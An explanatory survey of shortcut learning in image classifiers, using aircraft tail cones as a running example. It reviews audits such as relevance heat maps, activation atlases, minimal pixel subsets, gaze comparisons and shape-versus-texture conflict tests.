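# Shortcut cues in image classifiers: testing whether a model uses a diagnostic feature such as tail shape

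## What it means for a classifier to use or ignore a diagnostic feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, but the labels don't indicate which parts of the picture matter. For example, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-30 and its later derivative, the MD-87, both have two engines on the rear fuselage and a T-tail (the horizontal tailplane sits on top of the fin). An aircraft spotter can distinguish them by the tail cone, the tapering end of the fuselage, which comes to a point on the DC-9-30 and flattens into a wide blade on the MD-87. A classifier that names both aircraft correctly in many photographs may have used the tail cone, but it may equally have used the MD-87's longer fuselage, its fatter engine casings, or the colours of an airline that flew only one of the two. Accuracy on ordinary photographs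 cannot show which of these features it used.

Researchers often compare a model that gets right answers from the wrong evidence to Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

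### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple rule, such as setting negative results to zero. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. With only two classes, the prediction depends on s, the MD-87 score minus the DC-9-30 score. The usual formula for the probability of the MD-87 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 6 gives 99.8%.

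For each labelled photograph, training computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This calculation uses only the photograph's pixels and label, so relying on any pattern of pixels that correlates with the label will lower the loss, whether or not a spotter would accept that pattern as a reason for the identification.

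A cue that works early can also starve the others. The push that a photograph exerts on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. Suppose that 95 of 100 MD-87 photographs show a livery that no DC-9-30 photograph shows. Once the network puts those 95 at 99% on the strength of the livery, each of them pushes a fiftieth as hard as it did at 50%, and the network may have learned nothing about tail cones. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes what follows: the loss flattens on the majority, little signal remains for learning the feature that people care about, and the network overfits the few examples where the convenient cue fails. In the aircraft case it would more or less memorise the other five photographs. (Which of several predictive cues wins is a further matter, and formal accounts of it rest on experiments with planted cues.)

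### Diagnostic, coarse, incidental and shortcut cues

A diagnostic feature is a visible property that separates one class from the classes that look most like it, so whether a feature is diagnostic depends on which classes are compared. For example, a flat tail cone separates an MD-87 from a DC-9-30 but not from an MD-83, which also has one. An early MD-80 may have either tail cone shape, because the flat cone became standard only in mid-1987 and some operators refitted older aircraft.

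A coarse cue belongs to the object but is less specific, such as its overall outline, texture or colour. An incidental cue lies outside the object or has no bearing on its class, such as the background, a watermark or a fuel truck beside the wing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly distinguishes core features, which carry the meaning of the image, from non-core features, which correlate with the task but are peripheral or incidental to it.

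A shortcut cue predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class, so relying on it fails when the correlation breaks. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the image stays as fixed as possible.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition of shortcut learning, and builds its own by comparing features. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing algorithms rather than images, splits a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part carries during training, but adds none once the predictor is in use. Under this definition, a network could rely heavily on an aircraft's livery without the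 livery counting as spurious. This would happen if every photograph showed the tail cone clearly and the cone always determined the label, because the livery could then add no information, even in training. The looser definition above avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the cue predicts the label and whether it defines the class.

A classifier can reasonably rely on a coarse cue when that cue separates the classes. For example, three engines are enough to tell an MD-11 from a Boeing 737. A coarse cue such as the outline is a problem when another class shares it, or when it correlated with the label only by coincidence in the training photographs.

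### Aircraft photographs as a testing ground

Fine-grained recognition means telling apart classes that look alike. *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (Maji, Rahtu and colleagues, 2013) introduced FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of 10,000 photographs, 100 for each of 100 aircraft variants, such as the DC-9-30, the MD-80 and the MD-87. The variants are grouped into 70 families and 30 manufacturers. The team merged models that showed no visible difference, so a person can recognise each variant by eye. The single label 737-700, for example, covers 87 models. The feature that distinguishes one variant from another need not be a part with a distinctive shape. Many Boeing variants differ mostly in length, which is hard to judge from one photograph, and Maji and colleagues suggest that counting the windows may work best.

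Their own classifier, which counted small local patterns and used little information about their arrangement, is long obsolete, but its errors roughly show where coarse cues are enough. It recognised 94.1% of Eurofighter Typhoons, 33.3% of MD-87s, 14.7% of DC-9-30s and 6.1% of 737-300s.

Incidental cues get into such a dataset easily. The photographs came from about ten aircraft enthusiasts, and each image carries a banner 20 pixels high with authorship information. If the banner isn't cropped, the photographer's name stays in the image, and it is a clue to the aircraft if that photographer favours certain types. Airlines also tend to use certain airports. To weaken these links, the team compared the photographs of each variant by photographer, time, airline and airport, and picked 100 that were as unlike one another as possible. The accuracy of baseline classifiers then fell substantially.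 This suggests that they had relied on such links, though some of the drop may come from breaking up runs of nearly identical shots. The team chose not to confine each photographer's work to either the training or the test images, so any remaining link between photographer and aircraft is present in both. A classifier that exploits this link will score better on the test, and this can't be detected from the score.

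### When changing the feature changes nothing

Suppose a researcher edits a photograph of an MD-87 so that the tail cone comes to a point, and the classifier still labels it an MD-87. This result alone doesn't show that the network ignores tail cones, because four different situations can produce it.

- The feature is too small in the image, or hidden. Many networks shrink their input to 224 pixels on a side. If the aircraft spans 200 of those and the cone is a twentieth of its length, the cone is ten pixels long, and from the front it is invisible. The edit then barely altered the network's input, and the result is uninformative about the network. Looking at the shrunken picture is a reasonable first check.

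- The network does not encode the feature. Nothing in its activations distinguishes pointed cones from flat ones, so the later layers have nothing to work with.

- The network encodes the feature, but the output does not depend on it. A researcher can read the shape of the cone off the activations, for instance with a small second classifier trained for the purpose, and yet changing that shape leaves the class scores where they were.

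- Other cues carry the same information. The cone does contribute to the score, but the casings and the fuselage length point the same way and hold up the answer without it. This is redundancy.

A network ignores the tail cone if it doesn't encode it, or encodes it without any effect on the output. A network with redundant cues isn't ignoring the cone, because the cone may decide the classification when another cue is missing, such as when a truck hides the engines.

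### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A toy classifier with two cues makes redundancy easier to see. Let "cone" be 1 for a flat cone and 0 for a pointed one, and let "casings" be 1 for fat engine casings and 0 for slim ones. A positive score means MD-87. Here are three possible scoring rules:

- Either cue is enough: s = 4 × cone + 4 × casings − 2
- Both cues needed: s = 4 × cone + 4 × casings − 6
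- Casings only: s = 8 × casings − 4

| Picture | Either cue is enough | Both cues needed | Casings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cone, fat casings (a real MD-87) | 6: MD-87 | 2: MD-87 | 4: MD-87 |
| Pointed cone, fat casings (edited) | 2: MD-87 | −2: DC-9-30 | 4: MD-87 |
| Flat cone, slim casings (edited) | 2: MD-87 | −2: DC-9-30 | −4: DC-9-30 |
| Pointed cone, slim casings (a real DC-9-30) | −2: DC-9-30 | −6: DC-9-30 | −4: DC-9-30 |

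All three rules classify real aircraft perfectly, so their accuracy on real aircraft can't be used to distinguish them. A cue is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the prediction regardless of the other cue. The cone is sufficient but not necessary under the rule that accepts either cue, necessary but not sufficient under the rule that requires both, and neither under the casings-only rule. Its weight is exactly the same in the first two rules.

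Reshaping the cone on a real MD-87 changes the label only under the rule that needs both cues. A researcher who recorded only labels would wrongly treat the other two rules as equivalent, although their scores differ. Where either cue is enough, the score drops from 6 to 2 and the probability from 99.8% to 88%, while under the casings-only rule neither changes. Slimming only the casings in the original photograph separates these two rules by label. The answer stays MD-87 where either cue is enough (the score is 2) but flips under the casings-only rule (the score is −4). Slimming the casings after reshaping the cone flips the label under both rules, so it does not distinguish them. Real networks combine many more cues, and seldom by simple addition, so testing one feature at a time can miss a lot.

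Aircraft have this kind of redundancy. Vedaldi, Mahendran and colleagues, in *Understanding Objects in Detail with Fine-grained Attributes*, had crowd workers outline parts in 7,413 airplane photographs and label attributes of those parts. The parts were the whole airplane, wing, undercarriage, vertical stabiliser (the fin) and nose. To find attributes worth labelling, they asked people what differed between two planes, having found that people who described a single plane gave little detail. This method comes close to applying the definition of a diagnostic feature, although their data has no separate outline for the tail cone, which falls within the fuselage.

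The team then trained separate classifiers for each attribute, each of which received only one region of the picture. They measured normalised average precision, which reflects how well a classifier ranks pictures with the attribute above pictures without it. Chance is 1%. On whether the tail carries an engine, the classifier given the wing scored 28.2% and the one given the fin scored 24.3%. This is probably because planes with engines at the tail often have none on the wings, so a wing without engines suggests a tail with one. The background alone scored 55.5% on whether the plane is an airliner, against 74.6% for the airplane itself, and it was better than the undercarriage at identifying seaplanes (15.0% to 10.3%). By contrast, the nose was the best single region for detecting engines and sensors on the nose, a category that includes propellers, at 55.0%, compared with 22.6% for the wing.

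These figures measure how much information each region offers, not what a classifier relies on when it receives the whole image. But they illustrate the concern raised by Vedaldi and colleagues that a classifier trained on whole images to recognize an attribute may learn the attribute's context more than the attribute itself.

### Lists of diagnostic features can be wrong

We learn little from these tests if the feature is not diagnostic. Language models can now produce lists of features in bulk, but some of the entries are false. In *Instruction Distillation*, Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026) had two multimodal models (language models that also take images) write three identification rules for each training picture, including one on what separates the class from its look-alikes. The models later received these rules instead of example images when classifying new photographs.

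The rules printed in the appendix for three aircraft do not match the planes. An MD-11 has one engine under each wing and a third at the base of the fin, but one set of rules lists three under-wing engines, and the other lists four and a T-tail, which the plane does not have. One rule is to check for a tapered tail cone "characteristic of Boeing aircraft", though the MD-11 is a McDonnell Douglas design. The line about four under-wing engines, a T-tail and a pointed nose also appears word for word for the Boeing 707-320, so it could not distinguish the two planes even if it were true of both.

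A separate language model, acting as judge, nevertheless rated the aircraft rules highly, giving them 4.78 out of 5 for describing what is visible and 4.42 for not inventing features. Those are averages over 100 random aircraft images, so some of the rules could still be very bad. In a more informative experiment, Jindal and colleagues withheld the training picture and had the model write its rules from the class name alone. Accuracy on aircraft fell by only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, so much of the useful content apparently came from what the model already associated with the name. The rules did raise the smaller model's accuracy, from 7.9% with no examples to 30.2% with one. But each rule came with the class name of a training picture that resembled the query, so a right answer is weak evidence that the rule was true.

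A classifier makes no error by ignoring a feature that doesn't distinguish the two classes, but a test built on that feature would count this as a failure. A researcher therefore has to check that the tail cones of the two classes differ in the photographs, including those of refitted aircraft, before editing any images.

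## Audits of trained classifiers: heat maps, gaze and minimal images

The simplest way to look for a shortcut cue is to examine what a trained classifier's answers depend on, without retraining it. The best-known such audits date from 2019 to 2023. Most of the networks they examined are now obsolete, so the audits' percentages do not describe current classifiers. The methods have lasted longer, and one useful case comes from 2026.

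### A source tag on horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in several zones of a picture and adds up weighted evidence from them. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%.

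To find out what each classifier used, the team made heat maps, image overlays that show how much each region contributed to a prediction. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the class score backwards through the layers. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

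The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright tag from an online collection of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag, and apparently nobody had noticed it in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

The team then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from car to horse. These edits showed that the tag was necessary for the classifier's answer on the first picture and sufficient to change its answer on the second. The team used the heat map to choose which edits to try.

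Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier describes each zone of the picture separately, which makes a cue that always sits in the same corner easy to learn. The neural network started with filters learned from ImageNet that already responded to animals, so the tag would have improved its predictions less.

### Sorting heat maps into groups

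Nobody can study thousands of heat maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of a class and shrink each one to a grid of 20 × 20 values.
2. Link each heat map to the few others that resemble it most.
3. Write the links as a matrix and compute its eigenvalues. If the heat maps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. If a few links join the groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger.
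4. Show a person the groups, with examples from each.

This procedure sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses into four groups. In one group the evidence lay on a horse and rider, and in another on the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses. In the other two it lay on the tag, which appears in a different place on portrait and landscape photographs. The procedure found only one group when the team applied it to the photographs themselves or to the neural network's heat maps, so the four groups reflect how the Fisher vector classifier worked, and not just which photographs look alike.

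The procedure also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the team had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepted only square pictures, so the team had scaled the longer side of each photograph to 256 pixels and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs the edge is usually sky, so the filled strips become smooth blue bands. In one group of aeroplane heat maps, the highlighted areas lay on these bands.

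To test the idea, they filled the strips in other ways, and the network's output changed greatly. The aircraft and the real sky were the same in every version, so the change must have come from the filling. The aeroplane score may depend on the blue band, or the new borders may have produced an off-distribution image, meaning one unlike anything in training, which can disturb the output for that reason alone. Putting the same borders on pictures of other classes would help separate these explanations.

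Heat maps can also correct a wrong guess about a shortcut. The neural network detected horses at a different rate when a hurdle was in the picture, which suggested that it used the hurdle as a cue. But its heat maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider. The difference may instead be due to the unusual pose of a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump.

### Features that trigger a class by themselves

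A heat map describes a single picture, whereas *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) charts what one network responds to across a million ImageNet photographs. The network was InceptionV1, which won the ImageNet competition in 2014. The team recorded its activations at one random position in each photograph, arranged them on a plane with similar ones close together, and averaged those in each grid cell. For each average, a program generated an image that would produce roughly those activations. The team also estimated which classes each cell supports by multiplying its average activations by the rate at which each class score would rise as those activations increase.

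Many of the cells that support a class do not show the object. For example, patches of open water without an animal supported several classes of sea animal. Windows, a crane and water supported the class "fireboat". The windows alone supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so mainly the water distinguished the two classes. Noodles similarly helped distinguish a wok from a frying pan.

Charts like this suggest edits that few people would think of. Adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", presumably because red stitching on white leather looks something like teeth and gums. This intervention shows that the baseball pattern can outweigh whatever supported "grey whale" in that photograph, but not how much the network uses a similar pattern to recognise sharks in ordinary photographs.

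Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that can trigger a class when the object is absent. They started from the weighted sum of activations that gives each class score in the last layer, and regrouped its terms into components using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The components capture how the training pictures of one class differ from each other. For hummingbirds, the second component responded to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

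The team started from a plain grey image and gradually changed it to increase a component's contribution, to see what that component responds to. For example, if the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird, but the network still gave "hummingbird" a high probability, the team treated the feature as suspect. This method works only with a network made resistant to tiny malicious changes in its input, because otherwise the generated image is meaningless noise. One person checked ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. After a second person reviewed the list, 322 suspect features remained, in 230 classes.

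In the more convincing step, the team used the components to search the web for real photographs that showed the suspect feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of graffiti as freight cars, bird feeders as hummingbirds, and eucalyptus as koalas. Because nobody edited these photographs, traces of editing can't explain the wrong labels. A 2026 test examined the freight car class further, using generated images.

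These examples, however, are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they first appear, because an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes, and none of them is "graffiti" or "bird feeder". Any answer to such a picture is wrong, and "hummingbird" is an informed guess for a feeder. The high probabilities, 78% to 94% for the feeder pictures that the team printed, are harder to excuse. The strongest cases are photographs of bees on a feeder, because "bee" is one of the classes and the classifiers still answered "hummingbird". The team searched for pictures of this kind, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how often.

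Neuhaus and colleagues also say that a classifier may have learned the bird well and also learned the feeder. In a further experiment that supports this reading, they removed the suspect components' positive contributions from the class scores. This made the classifiers much less dependent on the suspect features and had a negligible effect on accuracy for ordinary test pictures. For most of these pictures, then, the other evidence was enough without the feeder or the graffiti, as in the toy classifier with two redundant cues.

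### How few pixels are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how much of a picture one can take away before a classifier loses its confidence. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes. The procedure finds what they call a sufficient input subset:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.
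2. Mask a single pixel by giving it the average value over all pictures, note the network's confidence, and put the pixel back. Do this for each of the 1,024 pixels.
3. Permanently mask the pixel that mattered least.
4. Repeat with the pixels that are left until all of them are masked. The pixels that survived longest are the most useful ones.
5. Starting from the fully masked picture, put the pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches 99% again. The pixels now visible are the sufficient input subset.

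This takes 1,024 + 1,023 + ... + 1 = 524,800 runs of the network for one tiny picture. An ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels would need about four billion, so for ImageNet the team used the network's gradients, which estimate the effect of every pixel at once, and masked pixels in batches. These subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the subsets contained on average less than 5% of an image's pixels, or about 50. Given exactly 5% of each image's pixels, a standard network (ResNet20) classified 92.5% of test images correctly, the same as with whole images, and its average confidence was slightly higher. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence.

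Four people then tried to classify the remnants of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see whole pictures. Their correct answers may have come from colour, since a few blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Their accuracy rose when 30% of the pixels were visible, and rose again at 50%.

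The procedure looks for evidence that is sufficient for the network's answer, which may not be the evidence that decides the answer on a whole picture. Its result therefore does not show that the network ignores the object and relies on scattered, meaningless dots. Suppose we run the procedure with a threshold of 85% on the toy aircraft classifier, in which either the flat tail cone or the fat engine casings is enough for "MD-87". It will keep one cue and discard the other, although both have the same weight. If it keeps the casings, the result is identical to that of a classifier that never used the cone.

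The search can also pick from an enormous number of combinations of 50 pixels out of 1,024. The same networks do no better than chance on a random 5% of the pixels. When the team used one ResNet18 to select remnants, that network scored 94.8% on them, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, scored 25.8%. The remnants are thus partly tailored to the network that guided the search. In this respect they resemble adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a particular network, although here every visible pixel keeps its original value.

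Carter and colleagues reply to this that new networks they trained from scratch on only the 5% remnants reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on the remnants of test pictures. This also worked when the new network had a different design from the one that chose the pixels. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the benchmark. However, the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the positions of the visible pixels may reveal that prediction to the new network. Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, found this problem in their own data, where the pattern of deleted pixels was enough to identify the class. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels avoid the problem, because no prediction guides the choice. They scored 50% to 54%, so a sparse scatter of pixels carries a lot of information, but far less than the higher scores suggest.

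The location of the pixels is even weaker evidence. In ImageNet photographs, the subsets clustered along the borders. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. Carter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But some of the preference for borders may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster, gradient-based search also favoured the edges, but it gave a different map from the pixel-by-pixel search, even though both sets of pixels were sufficient.

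In 2019, Brendel and Bethge found a similar result for small patches using networks called BagNets. A BagNet scores each patch of a photograph separately and combines the scores, so it can't use the arrangement of the patches. BagNets still did surprisingly well on ImageNet, which suggests that ordinary networks may also rely on local detail. Local detail isn't always a shortcut, because a diagnostic feature such as a tail cone or a propeller can fit inside one patch, though the length of a fuselage usually can't.

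### Where people look on a bird

In most of these audits, a researcher judged by eye whether the highlighted region was sensible. Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, replaced this judgement with measurements of where people look. They used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each participant studied pictures of two similar species side by side for as long as they liked. They then saw a new picture of one of them for three seconds, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and had to say which species it was. The 25 participants had no special knowledge of birds, and five of them viewed each photograph.

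In 84.4% of the photographs, participants looked longest at the body part on which the two species differed most, according to the attributes recorded in the dataset. This check covered seven parts (head, beak, breast, belly, back, wing and leg) but not the tail, so the figure does not measure how well people find a diagnostic tail.

The team compared the gaze maps with four kinds of heat map from a network that identified 85.6% of the birds correctly. In one example, people looked at white feathers on a black wing, while the network's heat maps were strongest on the yellow head. To test which regions were more informative, the team kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each photograph, blanked the rest and trained a new network on these images. With 5% of the pixels, the new network reached 81% accuracy when the pixels were ranked by human gaze and about 70% when they were ranked by a heat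 map. With more pixels, the difference mostly disappeared. Averaged over all the pixel percentages, the scores were 0.716 for gaze and 0.706 for Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method.

Two problems limit what this result shows about the original network. First, the experiment measures how useful the pixels are to a new network. If the original network relied on poor evidence, a perfectly accurate heat map would highlight that evidence and get a low score. Second, participants always saw a species next to the same look-alike, so where they looked may indicate which pair was on the screen. This could account for some of the 81%.

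Rong and colleagues also trained a network with additional close-ups of the regions that people had looked at, and its accuracy rose from 85.6% to 88.0%. Close-ups chosen with Grad-CAM raised it to 87.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on human gaze.

Their individual examples bear more directly on diagnostic features. The original network misclassified an Orange-crowned Warbler as a Nashville Warbler, and its heat map highlighted the belly, which is yellow in both species. After training with gaze, the heat map highlighted the throat, where the species differ. In a second example, the diagnostic feature is the tail. The original network's heat map highlighted a piece of background, which Rong and colleagues say the network mistook for the tail. This reading is plausible but rests on a heat map for one photograph, from a class they chose because gaze training had helped it so much. They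 could have tested it by replacing that piece of background and, separately, changing the tail.

In a third example, the gaze-trained network mislabelled a Caspian Tern as an Elegant Tern. Its heat map highlighted the feet, where people had also looked. Foot colour distinguishes a Caspian Tern from a Common Tern, but the feature that distinguishes it from an Elegant Tern is the beak. A heat map can therefore match human gaze and still highlight the wrong part for telling apart the two species the network confused.

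### A dark border on leopard pictures

Tongloy and Jomtarak carried an audit from heat map to edit to repair. They designed their classifiers for quantum computers and for optical benches that compute with light, but ran most of the experiments in simulation. The images were 32 × 32 pixels and came from the ten largest object classes of Caltech-101, an older collection of photographs. The main quantum models have only 432 and 1,460 trained parameters and reach 52% and 55% accuracy, while a small conventional neural network reaches 85% on the same data.

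An advantage of these designs is that a simple formula splits the measured probability of a class exactly into contributions from different parts of the encoded picture. For one of the quantum models, the evidence for "leopard" lay along the top edge of the picture, because many of the leopard photographs had a dark frame. The top row of pixels in the leopard pictures had an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 for the row below it and 150 for the top row in other classes. In the median leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel border that covers 23% of the area.

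They then filled this ring with each picture's average colour. The model's accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, or 3 of the 30 test pictures, and its accuracy over all ten classes fell from 62% to 47%. That 15-point fall is about 45 of the 300 test pictures, and leopards can account for at most 27 of them. The other nine classes must have lost roughly 18 or more correct answers between them, although their pictures had no such frame. Filling the ring may have removed useful parts of those pictures or made them unlike those the model was trained on. Part of the fall for leopards may have the same cause.

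To fix this, they trimmed 4% from every side of every picture and retrained the classifier. For leopards, the share of evidence in the ring fell from 89% to 17%, which is less than the ring's share of the area, and the evidence moved to the body and legs. The retraining also introduced random cropping, so the trim may not account for all of the change.

Tongloy and Jomtarak call these results exploratory because they chose the trim after noticing the frame in maps of the test pictures, then reported accuracy on those same pictures. They later found the same dark frame in the training pictures, where the border held 98% of the leopard evidence. This makes it very likely that the shortcut was real, but the reported accuracy still comes from pictures used to choose the trim.

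### How far to trust a heat map

Different methods can produce very different heat maps for the same model. Tongloy and Jomtarak compared several methods on an optical classifier that was right on 73.0% of test pictures. They used each method to rank the pixels in each picture, removed the contrast from the top 5%, and classified the pictures again. Accuracy should fall sharply if a method finds the pixels that matter to the classifier.

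| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after deleting the top 5% |
|---|---|
| Exact contribution to the class probability | 8.7% |
| Gradient times pixel value | 9.0% |
| Effect of deleting each pixel alone | 9.3% |
| Strength of the pixel, ignoring the model | 55.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 62.0% |
| Random order | 70.6% |

Gradient size, one of the oldest kinds of heat map, did worse here than a ranking that ignored the model. The order of the methods may not carry over to ordinary networks, because this was one training run of an unusual model and the methods that did best are defined by something close to deleting pixels. Still, the result shows that a heat map can look reasonable and miss most of what the model's answer depends on.

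Another published check is to shuffle all of a classifier's trained values at random. If a heat map reflects what the classifier has learned, it should then change beyond recognition. Tongloy and Jomtarak ran this check on an optical classifier, using outlines of the objects drawn by people. With the trained classifier, positive evidence was 1.37 times as concentrated on the object as it would be if spread evenly. With the shuffled classifier, it was still 1.18 times as concentrated, because the object stood out in the encoded picture regardless of how the model processed it afterwards. The pattern of evidence for and against the class did change completely, but many heat maps do not separate the two kinds of evidence. A heat map concentrated on the bird or the aircraft is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises it.

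Neuhaus and colleagues say that heat-map methods have a mixed record of finding spurious features. Carter and colleagues warn that methods that favour sensible-looking explanations may hide a model's reliance on nonsense.

Even an accurate heat map shows only which part of an image affected the network's output. If it highlights the tail of an MD-87, the network may be responding to the flat cone, to an airline's paint on the fin above it, or to the contrast between dark metal and bright sky. These features occupy nearly the same pixels, so a researcher can separate their effects only by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

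## Shape, texture and colour: conflict and suppression tests

Researchers can separate cues that occupy the same pixels by altering one kind of cue throughout a picture and recording how the predictions change. In a cue-conflict test, shape points to one class and texture to another, and researchers record which cue the prediction matches. In a cue-suppression test, they weaken one cue in all the test pictures and measure how much accuracy falls. The best-known conflict test suggested that networks tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, while a suppression test from 2025 suggested that their accuracy depends more on shape, and both results can be true of the same network.

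### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, supplied the standard evidence that networks prefer texture. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides the same small filters across the whole picture.) Many researchers then assumed that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The team found that networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have almost no texture. But these pictures are off-distribution for a network trained on photographs, so their strangeness alone might explain the poor results. The team therefore made pictures with natural-looking detail in which shape and texture disagree:

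1. Collect 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, airplane and clock. Collect 48 texture pictures, three per category. For an elephant this is a close-up of skin, and for a bottle it is a picture crowded with bottles. Keep only pictures that all four of the networks under test classify correctly.
2. Merge a cat photograph with elephant skin by style transfer. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until two conditions roughly hold. The activations at each position in a trained network resemble those for the cat photograph, which preserves the cat's contours. And for each pair of filters i and j, the sum over all positions p of aᵢ(p) × aⱼ(p), where a is the activation, resembles the sum for the elephant skin. These sums record which small patterns occur together but not where they occur, so they capture texture without layout.
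3. Make five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture. Of these 1,280 pictures, leave out the 80 in which both cues belong to the same category.
4. Show the pictures to the networks and to ten people. Each person sees a picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and clicks on one of 16 icons. The instructions do not mention shape or texture.

An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. The measure, called shape bias, ignores the answers that match neither:

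shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

For example, a network that gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others has a shape bias of 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

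The formula leaves out wrong answers, meaning those that match neither cue, so it measures preference between the cues rather than ability to recognise them. A network that gave one shape answer and 1,199 wrong answers would have a shape bias of 100%. This matters because, as the team acknowledges, both people and networks had trouble recognising a substantial fraction of the pictures.

The preference for texture depends on the training images and is not built into the design of these networks. Geirhos and colleagues also replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered images. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs.

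### Objections to the forced choice

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a cue can decide a network's answer in a conflict test even if the network doesn't depend on it for ordinary photographs. The cue may decide the answer only because it is very prominent in the test image. Testing only shape against texture also leaves out colour, and the method is hard to apply to medical scans or satellite images.

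They raise three further problems with how the test was carried out:

- The texture pictures contain more than texture. They keep their colours, and a "clock texture" made from a shop display of clocks contains recognisable dials, which are local shapes.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence from everywhere in the picture therefore receives more evidence for the texture class.
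- The icons that people clicked on show outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Earlier results partly support the objection about backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict pictures by filling a silhouette with another object's texture and leaving the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these, though the team considers them harder to interpret. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on 40 similar pictures. The network gave the shape class a higher probability than the texture class in 17 of them, a shape preference of 42.5%. This is far above VGG-16's 17.2% on the style-transfer pictures, although the two studies used different pictures and counted differently.

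The result also depended on the kind of object. VGG-19 gave the shape class a higher probability than the texture class for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals, so a single figure for shape bias may not apply equally to aircraft and birds. However, its top answer was the shape class in only five pictures and the texture class in four, so most of the comparisons were between two low probabilities and the differences often mean little.

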